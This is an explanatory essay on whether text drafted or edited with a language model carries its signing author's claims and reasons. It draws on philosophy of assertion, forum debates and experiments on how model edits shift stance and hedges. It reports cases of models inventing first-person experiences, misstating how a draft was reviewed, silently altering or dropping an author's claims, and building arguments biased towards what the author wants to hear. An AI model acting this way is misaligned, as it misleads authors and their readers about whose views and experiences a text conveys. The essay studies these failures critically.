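# Whether text written with a language model reflects its author's claims and reasoning

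## How language models come to write in an author's name

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of writing to continue text, and then learns from people's ratings to give the answers they prefer. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. People use them to fix spelling, rework a clumsy paragraph or write a whole article, and many then publish the result under their own names. Assisted text is text that appears under a person's name and that a language model helped to word. Its author is the person who signs it and whom readers hold responsible for it, even if the model chose the words.

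Ghostwriters and heavy-handed editors have always existed, but before language models, someone who signed a letter to the local paper had usually chosen its words, and in doing so had usually decided what to claim and why. Readers could therefore be fairly confident that the letter reflected the signer's claims and reasoning. They can be less confident when a language model helped write the text, and how much less depends on what the model did.

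### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. After "The library should open on", the token "Sundays" might get a probability of 0.4, "weekends" 0.2 and "Mars" almost nothing (the numbers are invented). The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

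P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

where t₁ is the first token and the bar means "given". In the first stage of training, developers run the model over human writing and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. A model that does well at this has picked up grammar, a great many facts, and the usual shape of an opinion piece.

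After the first stage of training, a model may continue a request instead of carrying it out, because text that begins with a question might go on with more questions. The second stage trains the model to respond as an assistant. People look at two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers commonly fit a scoring program to many such choices and then adjust the language model towards answers that score high. Methods vary, and at some companies other models now do part of the rating. But a rater typically sees a request and two answers, and doesn't know what the person who made the request believes. Neither stage checks whether the reasons in an essay are those of the person who asked for it.

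When a request leaves something out, a language model fills it in by default. Suppose Dana, a nurse who wants her town's library to open on Sundays, types a single line asking for a short opinion essay to send to the local paper. Thousands of different essays would satisfy that request, and the model has to produce one of them. Once the text has reached "Sunday opening matters because", nearly all the likely continuations are reasons, so the model writes one, whether or not Dana has ever thought of it. Training also discourages gaps, because the raters who compare models' responses seldom prefer an essay that has them. If Dana asks, a current model will generally leave gaps or question her first. She can also paste in her old letters on the subject, which leaves less for the model to fill in.

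A model tends to fill the gaps in a request with whatever is common. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, cite earlier findings that models from different companies give strikingly similar responses to open-ended prompts. If Dana's neighbour sends the same one-line request, the two of them may well sign much the same argument. Default punctuation is easier to spot and count than stock reasons. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, trace models' frequent use of em dashes to kinds of writing, such as journalism and academic prose, that can be overrepresented in training data. They found that em dashes had become about twice as frequent on recently published webpages as in 2023. Nobody has a comparable count for stock reasons.

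### Degrees of assistance

Suppose Dana does write a draft. It reads, in part: "I think the libary should open Sundays. A lot of us at the hospital work Saturdays and cant get there. When I do get one off, every table is taken. It would probably cost something but they could shut Monday mornings when nobodys in."

If Dana asks only for proofreading, the model corrects "libary" and adds the missing apostrophes. Light editing might also change "A lot of us at the hospital work Saturdays" to "Many hospital staff work on Saturdays". The new sentence is smoother and makes nearly the same claim, but it drops the word "us", which told readers that she was speaking from experience.

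Dana might instead dictate the piece into her phone. She starts with the Monday idea, goes back to the crowded tables, and corrects herself about which morning is the quiet one. A model that cleans up the transcript keeps most of her words but has to choose which version of each remark to keep and what order to put them in. It also adds connecting words. If Dana mentioned the full tables and the need for Sunday opening a minute apart, and the clean copy joins them with "because", the model added that inference, though she may have meant it.

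A heavy rewrite could turn her draft into "Sunday opening would give shift workers the access that Saturday crowds deny them, at little cost if the library closed on quiet Monday mornings." Every idea in that sentence can be traced to her draft, but "would probably cost something" has become "at little cost". The rewrite has also dropped "probably", which limited what she was committing herself to. Experiments can measure how often models make changes of this kind.

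Drafting from notes leaves more to the model. Dana's notes might read "Sundays. Hospital shifts. Sat full. Mondays?" To write this up, the model must decide what "Mondays?" means. It could be a proposal to close on Mondays, a worry about Monday staffing, or a reminder to look up the hours. With the one-line prompt, Dana supplies only the conclusion. The model might then write about pupils revising for exams and lonely pensioners, and add that towns with longer library hours have seen visits rise.

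| Kind of help | Who supplied the claims | Who supplied the reasons | Who supplied the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Dana | Dana | Dana, apart from corrections |
| Light editing | Dana, with small shifts possible | Dana | Mostly Dana |
| Cleaning up a dictated draft | Dana, with the model selecting | Dana, with some links from the model | Mostly Dana, in the model's order |
| Heavy rewriting | Dana, with changes of strength and scope likely | Mostly Dana | The model |
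| Drafting from notes | Dana in outline, the model in detail | Partly each | The model |
| Drafting from a one-line prompt | Dana for the conclusion, the model for the rest | The model | The model |

In practice, the levels of assistance are less distinct. Researchers who study assisted text treat it as a range. *MixDetect* (2026), a paper on locating AI edits word by word, describes one that runs from minor grammar correction through paraphrase to substantial rewriting. It also points out that most detection tools give a whole text one label or score, even though the model's share can differ from part to part. For example, Dana might write her opening about the hospital herself and have the model add a paragraph on costs.

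The length of an exchange with a language model is a poor guide to what the author supplied and what the model supplied. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) grades how a passage was produced on a scale that runs from no generative AI, through a simple prompt, a detailed prompt and a conversation, to a designed workflow of many steps. The difference between a simple and a detailed prompt matters here because a detailed prompt can contain the argument the author wants to make. A conversation is harder to place, since an author could use ten turns to supply her own points or only to ask for punchier wording.

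*An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (2025) reports that many participants began by asking ChatGPT for a draft before they had written one themselves. One told it to pretend to be a college student who had to write an essay on "your perspective" on machines in society. Participants would then read the result and ask for changes. One asked ChatGPT to remove self-driving cars and add "another good example" that people use daily, and ChatGPT came up with the new example. Some participants also asked ChatGPT to review an essay it had written, which means that a student can truthfully say "I only used it for editing" about a text they contributed very little to.

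People who are free to use a language model as they like vary widely in how much of their text they have it write. Abdulhai and colleagues paid 100 Americans, all native English speakers, to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chat window with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to use however they liked. Twenty-eight of the 55 had the model generate less than 40% of their text, according to their own reports and the researchers' check of the transcripts, and the other 27 relied on it extensively. Twelve people refused to let it generate any of the essay. Nobody in the experiment was publishing under their own name on a subject they had chosen, so the split could be quite different among people who sign their work.

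### How many people write this way

More than a billion people now use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and writing is still among its leading uses, along with practical guidance and looking things up. Writing is especially common at work. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sorted a representative sample of conversations by topic in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) and found that writing was the most common topic in the work-related ones. A summary of that study by D3, a research institute at Harvard, puts writing at 40% of work messages. About two-thirds of those messages ask ChatGPT to edit, critique, summarize or otherwise change existing text, and the summary concludes that for the average professional ChatGPT is more an editor than a ghostwriter. That conclusion may be right, but the messages were counted one by one, and the students' habits suggest that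 a model could have written some of the existing text earlier.

In US surveys, the share of people who say they use AI to write depends heavily on the question. *How Often Does the Public Use AI for Humanities Tasks?* (Fuqua and Townsend, January 2026) found that 44% of adults had ever used AI to revise something they had written, and 40% to write a paragraph or more. For each task, 15% did so at least weekly. In March, 28% said yes when Quinnipiac University (2026) asked about AI "writing something for them". In April, YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) found 24% for drafting or proofreading and 20% for writing an email to someone, while 52% said they would not consider using AI for such an email. Part of the spread probably reflects the different degrees of help the questions describe, since people who have had a sentence tidied may well say yes to "revise or improve" and no to "write for you".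 Part of it may come from the polls' different samples. Among people who use AI at all, Ipsos (2026) found that 59% had ever used it to write or edit text.

The rise in the use of AI for writing is clearer than how common it is. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?*, a 2026 follow-up to an earlier poll, reports that the share of Americans who never use AI to write fell from 60% to 51%, while the share who use it at least weekly rose from 12% to 17%.

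The earlier poll, from August 2025, is more useful for telling what the writer and the model each contributed, because YouGov asked people who write with AI what they use it for. Half said they used it to generate ideas. Forty-eight percent had it revise particular sentences or phrases, 33% had it revise entire documents, and 35% had it write parts of documents. Eighteen percent had it write whole documents that they then edited, and 8% had it write whole documents that they sent out unedited. Respondents could pick several uses, and they were describing messages and memos as well as essays. Scales that run from proofreading to ghostwriting tend to miss the most common use, generating ideas, where someone may write every word themselves but still pass on the model's reasons.

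On the open web, the evidence comes from detectors, programs that estimate from the wording alone whether a model wrote a text. Bestvater and colleagues ran one over 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026 and found significant signs of AI writing or editing in 10% of them. The rate was around 1% on .edu and .gov sites, and 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Pew Research Center, which published the study, notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and that those pages are not a random subset. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT existed, presumably by mistake. A larger limitation is that it measures only wording, so a page that someone argued out in full and then had a model rewrite could score much like a page that a model expanded from one line.

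### Four questions about the finished text

Whether assisted text represents its author is really four questions, and Dana's essay can get a different answer to each.

The heavily rewritten essay does not quite say what she believes. She thinks Sunday opening would cost something, but the essay says it would cost little. Whether signing the essay still makes that sentence her assertion depends on what counts as an assertion.

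The essay from the one-line prompt reaches exactly Dana's conclusion but gives different reasons. Dana came to her view through missed Saturdays and crowded tables, while the essay argues from exams and loneliness. She could still sign it without feeling that she had misled anyone. But if a librarian wrote in to show that pupils hardly ever come at weekends, that would refute the essay and leave Dana's opinion unchanged.

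An argument is sound when its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, regardless of who wrote it. Dana's own draft, with only the spelling fixed, states what she believes and why, but its argument is shaky because full tables on a Saturday don't show how many people would come on a Sunday. A model working from one line might write a better argument with real visitor numbers, or an equally smooth one with wrong numbers.

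Answerability is an author's ability to say, when asked, why they believe a given sentence of the text. Suppose Dana uses a language model to write an essay arguing that the library should open on Sundays, and a councillor writes to ask which towns saw visits rise after they extended their hours. If the claim came from the model and Dana let it through, she can't answer. If she instead spent an evening tracing the claim, found two towns where it held, and cut everything else she couldn't confirm, she could defend every line, even though she didn't choose the words. The essay's reasons would still not be the ones that first made her want the library open on Sundays.

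## What makes a text an author's own assertion

Readers who see Dana's name under an essay know whom to hold responsible for it. It is harder to know whether she is also asserting each sentence, because that depends on what a person does when asserting something. Philosophers studied that question long before language models existed.

### What an assertion commits a speaker to

To assert something is to claim that it is true, but the same words can be used without making that claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives the example of someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street", which leaves open whether it is raining. Similarly, an actor who says on stage that he works in the biology department isn't inviting the audience to believe that he does. A declarative sentence on a page is therefore an assertion only if someone puts it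 forward as true.

On an account that philosophers have adapted from Paul Grice's article "Meaning" (1957), a speaker asserts a proposition p to a hearer when the speaker intends:

1. that the utterance make the hearer believe p,
2. that the hearer recognise this intention, and
3. that the hearer believe p at least partly because of it.

Suppose Dana leaves a photograph of the packed reading room on a councillor's desk. The councillor will believe the room was packed whatever Dana intended. But when she writes "every table is taken", she wants readers to believe it partly because she is telling them so. If a model wrote that sentence and she skimmed past it, she had no such intention about the tables, though she did intend to persuade readers to support Sunday opening.

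In the 1970s Robert Stalnaker described assertion by its effect on the conversation, whereas Grice's account is about the speaker's mind. People in a conversation share a common ground, the propositions they all take for granted while talking. Stalnaker represents it as the set of possible worlds in which all of them are true. An assertion that nobody challenges removes the worlds in which it is false. Once Dana's letter has gone unanswered, the worlds in which the library is half empty on Saturdays are removed, and next week's correspondent can begin "Since the library is full on Saturdays". A detail that a model invented would enter the common ground just as easily if readers took it for Dana's. But so would a conjecture that everyone agreed to accept for the sake of discussion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so Stalnaker's account doesn't explain why an assertion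 carries more weight than a conjecture.

To assert something, an author must also be liable for it. Marsili (2024) calls this accountability, meaning that someone who asserts p takes responsibility for p being true and is open to criticism if it isn't. Ludwig, in *Proxy Assertion*, describes assertion as a cooperative act in which the speaker permits the audience to rely on her, so that they can hold her to account if she didn't believe what she told them. Michael Rescorla holds that the speaker's duty arises only after the assertion, when she must defend it or take it back if someone challenges it.

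Philosophers disagree about how good a speaker's grounds must be before asserting something. Timothy Williamson holds that one must assert only what one knows, while others require truth, belief or justification. The experiments reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy have produced conflicting results. Turri told participants about Maria, whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex, and asked whether she should tell a guest that she owns one. Most said no, which suggests that they considered a false statement improper even when the speaker had good reason to believe it. Reuter and Brössel instead asked whether the statement was permissible, and removed a hint that the inventory is sometimes wrong. Most participants then accepted the statement. Marsili and Wiegmann later found that participants had taken Turri's "should" as advice on how Maria could best achieve her aims.

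The recent results support justification as the standard for assertion, and Mikkel Gerken adds that a speaker is justified only if she could put her reasons into words. By that standard, a sentence that the model got right by luck is still a bad assertion for Dana to make.

Grounds matter because listeners can rarely check for themselves. John Hardwig argued in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if she has good reason to think that somebody else does. Testimony is an assertion that a speaker offers for others to rely on in this way, and for which they can question her and hold her to account. Elizabeth Fricker, whose advice to hearers is reviewed in DuVall's *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (2026), says they should look for the best explanation of why the speaker said what she said, and believe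 her if it is that she was sincere and knew what she was talking about. That explanation is harder to find when a language model helped write the text. The best explanation of a sentence in Dana's essay may be that similar sentences are common at that point in an opinion piece, and a reader who assumes that Dana composed it won't consider that possibility.

Papers disagree on whether a language model can itself assert or testify. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, and must be open to sanction by those it deals with. On their view, some fine-tuned models may meet the first requirement but fail the second. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches a similar conclusion on the grounds that cooperative speakers owe one another respect and nobody owes respect to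 a language model. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) is more sympathetic to the idea that chatbots assert, but treats the objections to it as weighty. DuVall argues that a model can count as a credible expert under the right conditions, but never as an ordinary testifier.

Most of this dispute doesn't need to be settled for signed text. According to *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a model inherits the products of testimony without the standing of a testifier, but review and correction can become possible again when a person takes up its output. Dana has taken up a model's output, and readers can question and criticise her, but it is still in doubt whether the sentences are her testimony.

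### The argument that model text is not testimony

TsviBT (2025) argues in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* that people should not share text from a large language model (LLM) as if someone had written it. In TsviBT's view, readers care less about the words than about the thinking that produced them, and as of 2025, text from a language model has no such thinking behind it. TsviBT concludes that model text can't do what a person's writing does in communication, and that anyone who passes it off as a person's writing leaves readers with no thinking to engage with.

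TsviBT argues that the thinking behind a text matters even when two people who think differently publish identical texts, because readers do more than take in the words. They decide how far to believe the text, ask follow-up questions, watch how the author's view develops, and keep rough track of how often the author is right. All of this depends on where the text came from.

A little arithmetic makes the point about belief. Suppose a reader has no idea whether the reading room is full by ten on Saturdays, and then reads that it is. How far the sentence should move her depends on a ratio:

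odds after reading = odds before reading × P(sentence | room full) / P(sentence | room not full)

Dana writes from what she has seen. Suppose she would include the sentence 90% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false (all the numbers here are invented). The sentence is then 18 times as likely to appear if it is true, so it should raise a reader's confidence from 50% to about 95%. The neighbour's model has no information about this library and puts the sentence into 30% of such essays whether or not it is true, so the model's identical sentence should leave the reader at 50%.

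The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes the same point about arguments, in a post quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026). He says a text is stronger evidence that its view deserves attention if an expert chose the words than if a model produced the same ones. He agrees that a sound argument is sound whoever makes it, but readers have limited time, often lack expertise, and have to decide what to read before they can judge it. In the comments, Dale Miller replied that publication in a journal like *Ethics* is such strong evidence of quality that human authorship no longer matters much. Another commenter answered that published papers vary a great deal, and that the author has usually thought about the topic more deeply than any referee.

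The more readers have to take a sentence on trust, the more they need the thinking behind it. A commenter on TsviBT's essay imagined two posts. One is a 2,000-digit number that refutes the Collatz conjecture, which holds that if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, you always reach 1. In the commenter's example, anyone can easily check the number. The other post collects first-person accounts of human rights abuses from Vietnam veterans in nursing homes. If a model turned out to have produced both posts, the accounts would be worthless, but the number would be as valuable as before. Dana's essay contains sentences of both sorts. Anyone can read the Saturday closing time on the library door, but only she can vouch for the Saturdays she missed.

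The claim that model text has no thinking behind it drew more resistance. One commenter said that simply interacting with the models contradicts it. Another pointed out that a model given a hard scientific task writes code, looks things up and corrects itself. TsviBT replied that models may well have whatever mental states go into grammar, choosing between synonyms, and knowing the capital of Iraq, but lack the deeper concept-generating processes that novel science especially needs.

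That reply was about the models of 2025, and models have changed since then. By July 2026, commenters at Daily Nous were discussing what to make of conjectures that AI had proved. One commenter, Kenny Easwaran, had heard that models come up with fewer reusable ideas along the way than human mathematicians do, but he didn't know whether this was true or would remain true. An argument that rests on what models lack needs rechecking with each new generation of models.

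TsviBT argues that "LLM-generated text is not your testimony" even if models turn out to be genuine minds. Suppose Dana signed a letter that a colleague had written in full. There would be thinking behind every line, but readers would be wrong to take it for Dana's.

That alone doesn't justify the rule against sharing such text as one's own, because Dana may have read it carefully before she signed. TsviBT argues that if the text contains something surprising that a person in her position hasn't looked into, she doesn't know enough to publish it, and if she has looked into it, she could write something better herself. If nothing in it is surprising, TsviBT sees no reason to publish it. This argument assumes that people who understand a subject can write well about it in the time they have, but many can't, particularly in a second language.

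TsviBT also accepts that careful reading counts for something, as long as the author would have changed the text on finding fault with it. Suppose the neighbour checks the reading room, keeps the model's sentence if it is true, and would have struck it out 95% of the time if it were false. The sentence would then appear in 30% of her essays if true and 1.5% if false, a ratio of 20, which is slightly higher than Dana's. So when a fact can be checked directly, a sentence the author has checked can be as good evidence as one the author wrote. TsviBT predicts that people who really check will end up changing a great deal.

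### The answerability test

In March 2026 LessWrong, the discussion forum where TsviBT's essay appeared, revised its rules on text from language models, and authors must now label most of it. The moderator who announced the change quoted TsviBT's argument but thought readers could accept its conclusion even if they doubted its claim about models' minds: "It is merely sufficient that someone else produced the text." The moderator was mainly concerned with what happens when a reader asks an author why they are so confident of some sentence. An author who replies that they didn't write it and, now that they look again, aren't that confident has given a poor answer. The moderator saw the same fault in plagiarism, which steals credit and also misinforms readers about what the plagiarist believes.

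This test needs so little because a sentence normally comes from its writer's own thinking. When Dana writes "It would probably cost something", both the sentence and its "probably" come from her own rough estimate, and she can go back to that estimate if a reader asks. That connection is missing when anything or anyone else produces the sentence, whether a program without a mind, a program with one, or another person. The heavily rewritten version of her draft has "at little cost", and if a councillor asks why she is so sure, she will have to admit that she isn't. A moderator confirmed in the comments that LessWrong takes no position on whether model text can be testimony, but holds that it isn't the testimony of the person who publishes it.

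As one commenter objected, people can also fail the test with text they wrote themselves. Another agreed, but thought model text was much worse in this respect. A good answer can also be second-hand. Hardwig's point applies to Dana if she can say that the head librarian told her about Monday mornings, because a reader can then ask the librarian. "The model put it in" is not an answer of that kind, but if the model led her to a report, she can name the report instead.

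The test also doesn't cover whether a sentence is worth including. A second LessWrong moderator worried less about false statements beginning with "I" than about what people vouch for when they post. Someone who posts a sentence implies that it is interesting and belongs in the conversation, whether or not it expresses an opinion. A padded essay could pass the test if its author had excellent reasons for believing every line.

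### Whether endorsement is enough

Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, thought the new rules covered too much. He often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini along with samples of his past writing, and edits the result. He didn't want to label such posts as model output, and proposed in the LessWrong comments that authors could declare "I stand by the content of this piece", meaning that they stand by it as fully as if they had written every word. He added that he would cut anything from the model that he considered false testimony.

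On this view, considered agreement makes a text the author's own, however its words were produced. Academic practice lends this view some support. *Authorship without writing* draws a comparison with senior scientists, who may set a paper's scope and vouch for its integrity without writing any of it. In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, Schuklenk (2026) ties accountability for a paper's content to submitting it, through a named guarantor, rather than to composing it.

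A LessWrong moderator replied that Nanda's declaration was roughly the standard the site had in mind, but that too many people, including experienced users, misjudge whether they meet it. Another told him the text was fine if he wasn't worried that a reader would ask why he was so confident and it would turn out that he didn't agree with it. This test closely links endorsing a claim with being able to answer for it, but an author can still endorse a claim without being able to defend it. Dana could think over the model's claim that visits rose in towns with longer library hours, find it entirely plausible and endorse it, and still have no reason to give the councillor except that it's plausible. Endorsing the claim makes her responsible if it is false, but it doesn't give her grounds for it, and readers rely on testimony because they suppose the speaker has grounds.

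Stafiniak and Claude (2026), in *In Defense of Writing With an LLM*, defend a looser standard than endorsement. Łukasz Stafiniak runs a philosophy blog alongside a full-time job and publishes about an article a day, openly attributing the articles to Anthropic's model Claude. He brings ideas from years of reading and develops them with Claude over several hours. He keeps some of Claude's arguments, examples and citations because they are interesting, even where he wouldn't have written them. He and Claude call this closer to curation than to traditional authorship, and they say the result is not a faithful transcript of his considered views. Some articles pursue a line of thought on which neither would stake a reputation. They argue that a writer like him would otherwise produce no article at all, and that doing the thinking can be separated from writing the sentences.

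Readers can't treat most of what Stafiniak's articles say as his testimony, and he doesn't ask them to. He offers most of his positions as conjectures, which Stalnaker's account couldn't distinguish from assertions. It would be a problem if he signed the same articles alone and let readers take them for his settled opinions.

The article replies to *Don't Let LLMs Write For You* (Mills, 2026), in which Justis Mills, an editor, argues that human writing is evidence of human thinking. He says that people who write about something they don't understand produce a mess until they have sorted out the idea, whereas a model turns the same vague idea into clear prose at once. He also describes an experience that bears more directly on endorsement. Working to a deadline, he had Claude write a new abstract for an academic paper in response to reviewers' comments. It looked good and he was tempted to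 use it, but he rewrote it from scratch. In doing so, he noticed that Claude had included unnecessary material and stressed unimportant points, all of which he had missed while skimming.

One abstract is weak evidence, and an editor may notice more than most people do when rewriting. But Schwitzgebel describes the same mechanism at Daily Nous. He says that once an approximate word is on the page, it is easy for the author to let it stand, giving the text "passive after-the-fact assent". He also doubts that even experts know everything they are responding to when they choose their own words.

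Stafiniak and Claude reply to Mills that good prose has always been an unreliable sign of good thinking, since much academic philosophy is elegantly written but confused. But they also describe a problem that suggests endorsement is weaker than Mills makes it seem. A current model can take an author's own thesis and build claims, citations and implications around it that are consistent with one another but subtly biased towards what the author would like to be true. An author who reads the result will be inclined to agree with it for that reason. Stafiniak and Claude don't claim to have solved this problem.

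The disagreement is about whether approving a sentence can put an author in the same position as writing it. It can when the sentence states a fact that Dana can look up. Mills seems to have the stronger argument about emphasis and degree of confidence, because an author who is reading along has little reason to ask what she would have written instead.

### Speeches, dictation and invented surprise

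A politician who delivers a ghostwriter's speech asserts what is in it. This fits the endorsement view but is a problem for TsviBT's, since the audience is hearing a speechwriter's choice of words. Ludwig likens spokespeople who choose their own wording to ghostwriters. On his account, a principal authorises a spokesperson to speak for him, the audience knows this, and she commits him to the gist of what she says. He can disavow anything that goes beyond her instructions or is more specific than what he meant to convey. In 2017, for example, people did not take the Trump administration to be committed to its spokesman Sean Spicer's remark that Hitler hadn't sunk to using chemical weapons. A principal can also adopt a spokesperson's phrasing afterwards, which commits him to it as if he had intended it, though adopting it doesn't mean he originally did.

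Butlin and Viebahn note that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions too. But Dana's readers don't know that anything else chose her words, and she has no press officer to blame for a stray detail. If visits to those libraries never rose, she can only defend the claim or retract it. TsviBT compares an author who disowns a failed claim as mere model text to someone who falsifies their accounts. Theories of proxy assertion are harder to apply when a chatbot talks to a user directly, and *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* presents an argument that they can't settle who is responsible in that case. When an author signs a text, the signature settles at least who is to blame for it.

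One commenter on TsviBT's essay thought that nearly the same complaint applied to human ghostwriters, and had never been a problem only because they cost so much more than a model. Price is surely part of the reason, but a minister's audience could also always have guessed that someone else wrote the speech, while readers of the local paper had little reason to suspect that of a nurse's letter. Ministers also have staff who can give journalists the source of a figure, so a ghostwritten speech can pass the answerability test even when the speaker alone would fail it.

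On every view, a dictated draft counts as its author's own assertion if the dictation is detailed enough. When Nanda described his method, a LessWrong moderator called transcription a completely different use, which the moderator hadn't thought of when considering the policy, and said it needed no label if the later editing was light. The speaker had the claims in mind before the model wrote anything, so he can go back to his reasons for them. Another commenter, two-thirds of the way through a long series of posts written this way, hadn't noticed the model adding or dropping points in unintended ways, and explained that the dictation was detailed enough to leave no gaps. A few dictated words, such as "Sundays, hospital shifts, Mondays?", would give the model about as much to go on as Dana's notes did.

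An author can't make a sentence her own by endorsing it if the model invented the experience it reports. Suppose the model gives Dana the sentence "I was surprised by how many pupils revise in the reading room", and she keeps it, thinking that pupils probably do revise there. She can come to agree with a general claim after reading it, but agreeing can't make it true that she was surprised. A LessWrong moderator used the phrase "I was surprised by X" to explain the purpose of the rules, saying that posts there should often report such reactions and that editing usually won't restore any real testimony once a model has made them up. Dana can delete the sentence or replace it with one about something that did surprise her.

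The surprise isn't the model's own either. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced models' statements about their own minds to training on example conversations, which makes first-person AI language the default. What a model then reports about itself varies with how someone frames the question and shows no dependence on the model's internal state.

The postscript to Stafiniak and Claude's article contains a slip of this kind. It opens by saying that a friend challenged them after reading a draft. Readers could not have detected the error from the text alone, but Stafiniak left the sentence in and added a note in brackets explaining that Claude had jumped to conclusions and that his friend had not seen the article.

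Readers can also suspect a report that is true. Buck, a LessWrong author, generated a post with Claude Opus 4.1 and then edited it substantially. A commenter on TsviBT's essay singled out the post's line about spending a lot of time online unsupervised as a teenager, saying that such statements lose their value if a model made them up. But Buck had also posted the draft he wrote before using the model, and it contained the line word for word.

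## Whether a model's edits keep the author's claims

Many authors give a model much less freedom than Stafiniak does. They write the whole text themselves, then ask the model to edit it, expecting it to improve the prose without changing the claims. Researchers can test this in experiments by comparing the edited text with the author's draft.

An edit can change a draft's stance, meaning which side it takes and how firmly. If Dana argues for opening the library on Sundays, and the edited version lists points for and against before suggesting a consultation, the stance has changed, even if every sentence is true. An edit can also change the content of a single claim. Dana wrote that every table is taken on her free Saturdays. Changing this to "The library is full at weekends" widens the claim to all Saturdays and to Sundays, when the library is shut. Finally, an edit can change how certain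 a claim is. Changing "It would probably cost something" to "It would cost something" removes a hedge, a word such as "may", "often" or "roughly" that limits what a sentence commits its author to.

Each of these can change while the others stay the same. A rewrite could support Sunday opening as firmly as Dana did but get the closing time wrong, or get every fact right but drop each "probably". A method that catches one kind of change can easily miss another, so it matters what the researchers measured.

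### Changes of stance

The experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues on essays about money and happiness gives some evidence about stance. In it, 55 people could use GPT-4o mini and 45 wrote without a model. The researchers then used GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, as a model judge, meaning a language model that rates or compares texts in place of people. It sorted the essays by whether they said money leads to happiness, said it doesn't, or stayed neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the 27 heavy users than among the people who wrote without a model, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.017). This is a relative increase, equivalent to a rise from 30% to about 51%, for example.

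The 28 people who used the model mostly for information or advice, and had it write little or nothing, wrote much like the 45 who had no model. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with their essays as the people who wrote alone.

The experiment can't show that the model made people neutral. The researchers randomly assigned who could use the model, but the participants chose how much to use it. Someone with no strong opinion about money and happiness may be more inclined to let the model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one unaided. Comparing all 55 participants who could use the model with the 45 who couldn't would have kept the benefit of random assignment, though it would have mixed the heavy users with people who had the model write nothing.

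The researchers also did not find out beforehand what the participants thought. Their opening questionnaire covered AI and writing habits but not money. Their conclusion that the generated essays "fail to convey users' actual opinions" is therefore a plausible guess.

One of the transcripts suggests how using a model could make an essay more neutral. A participant asked GPT-4o mini how money leads to happiness, a request for reasons on one side only. The answer began by describing the relationship as "complex and multifaceted" and ended with reservations about income levels and personal values. The participant used it only for reference and wrote an essay that opens with "I believe money can certainly lead to happiness". If someone had pasted in the model's answer instead, the essay would probably have been neutral.

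Abdulhai and colleagues also studied professional writing, using peer reviews from ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. The conference forbids reviewers to generate reviews with AI, but Pangram, a commercial detector, classed over 21% of about 75,000 reviews as generated. The researchers compared the reviews of 9,000 papers that had one human-written review and one generated review. The generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43, and the human ones 4.13. The gap is 0.3 of a point on a scale from 0 to 10, though the paper's abstract describes it as a full point.

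The generated and human reviews differed more in what they praised and criticised. Generated reviews listed clarity as a strength 32% less often than human reviews and lack of clarity as a weakness 58% less often, while they listed reproducibility as a strength 136% more often. This matters for the conference because its decisions rest on what reviewers say they value. It is weak evidence about whether the model changed reviewers' opinions or misreported them, because the two reviews of each paper came from different people, and reviewers who hand the job to a model may already have been more lenient or less interested in the writing.

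### Edits to finished drafts

In another experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues used drafts that people had already written, so the results don't depend on who would choose to use a model. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 university students each wrote an opinion piece for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on each draft, and the student revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are small, cheap models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced. They tried five instructions: revise the essay generally, make minimal edits, fix the grammar, finish the essay from its first paragraph, and expand on its ideas. They also tried the instructions without the expert's comments.

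The students made modest, varied changes to their drafts, while the models made far larger changes, all in much the same way. Under the general instruction, the models increased adjectives by 57% to 90% and cut pronouns by 40% to 60%. The researchers also scored how much each revision changed the draft's word frequencies, from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for no words in common. The students' revisions mostly scored 0.2 to 0.3. Claude, which changed the drafts least of the three models, averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions scored above 0.7.

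Different words can express the same claims, but the edits that removed pronouns probably removed some claims too, as removing "us" did in the light edit of Dana's draft.

In one of the paper's examples, a student gave four arguments for self-driving cars and four against before concluding in favour. GPT-5 mini kept the four arguments in favour and the conclusion. It replaced the four objections, including the student's concession that self-driving cars would take profits from other parts of the economy, with a general remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. It also added that continued investment was the responsible course.

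The researchers thought the edits tended to make essays more favourable to self-driving cars. In the experiment on money and happiness, heavy use of the model was associated with essays that took no side. So there is no reason to expect a model always to push a text towards the middle. The direction of the change may depend on the topic, or on whether the model starts from a question or a draft.

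The wording of the instructions weakens one of the paper's main claims, that models change the meaning of a text even when asked for small edits. The instruction that the paper calls "minimal" told the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, which is more than a small edit. The grammar instruction was narrower, but in the main comparison the model also received the expert's comments, which dealt with claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. Those comments gave the model some reason to change the content.

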